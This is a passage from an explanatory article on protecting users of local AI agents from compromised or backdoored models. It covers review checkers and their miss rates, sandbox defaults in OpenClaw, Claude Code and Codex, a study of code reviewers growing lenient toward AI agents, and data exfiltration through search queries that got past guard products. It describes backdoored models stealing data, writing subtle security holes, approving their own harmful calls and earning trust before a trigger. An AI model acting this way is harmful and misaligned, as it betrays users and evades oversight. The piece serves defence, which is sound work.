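If a checker misses 5.7% of theft attempts at random, it will block about 17 attempts on average before one succeeds. An owner who looked at the log after the first block would have plenty of time to delete the model. But misses may not be random, and a payload that the checker consistently misjudges would get through on the first attempt. The checker should also be a different model from the agent, ideally from another developer, because a backdoored model that reviewed its own calls could approve the theft.

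### What local agents allow by default

Most of these measures protect only users who turn them on. As of late 2026, OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, and the agent runs commands directly on the user's machine without asking. OpenClaw calls this default "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", because it considers the program a personal assistant for one trusted person.

OpenClaw's *Security* calls the default settings conservative. A normal installation accepts connections only from the same machine, and on most chat services a stranger who messages the agent gets a pairing code instead of an answer. These are good protections against outsiders who want to give the agent orders, but they do nothing about a compromised model, because the trusted owner has installed it and given it access. On an ordinary online computer, the defaults would give ProjectDiscovery's model everything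 it needed for the theft. An agent with the messaging tool can also send messages across chat services unless the owner restricts it.

Changing the defaults takes little effort. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* lists settings that block all commands, allow only those on a list, ask a person about the rest, or have a language model review them first. One command shows which rules are in force. An owner who wants protection without many interruptions could turn on the sandbox and use automatic review for commands that must run outside it.

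Other agents start with tighter settings. Since 14 August 2026, Claude Code has used automatic checks by default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. OpenAI's Codex, which ProjectDiscovery used for its demonstration, has a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. Caimito notes that the demonstration doesn't show which Codex settings would have stopped the theft. OpenAI uses sandboxing, automatic review, separate agent identities and activity monitoring for its own long-running agents.

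### Harm that permissions do not reach

If a backdoored model writes a program with a subtle security hole, its tool calls all look normal. Someone has to check the code itself to find the hole, and as reviewers gain experience, they seem to grow less critical of AI agents.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same span, their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, while the submissions stayed about the same size. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not just become more lenient in general.

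Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure the quality of the code. The agents received updates during the study and may have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. Either way, a sleeper agent would earn the same trust before its trigger appears. A firm can review security-critical code equally strictly no matter how well the model has done before, though this gives up some of the time the agent saves.

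Restricting a model's permissions also can't stop it from giving slanted or incomplete answers. A user can check important answers with a second model from a different developer, but both models may have been trained on the same poisoned text.

Data can also leave through a channel the agent needs for its work, such as outgoing email for an email assistant or search queries for a research assistant. Pallakonda and colleagues note that two guard products, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, failed to stop Zhang and Pei's attack, which stole data through web searches. A list of allowed network destinations would not help either if it included the search service.

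The dependable way to contain the damage is to separate private data from outgoing channels. One agent can read the firm's files but cannot send anything out, while another searches the web but cannot see the files. The user has to move information between them and decide what is safe to pass on. This works well for summarising contracts but is awkward for tasks like booking travel around a private calendar, because the agent needs the data and the connection at the same time.
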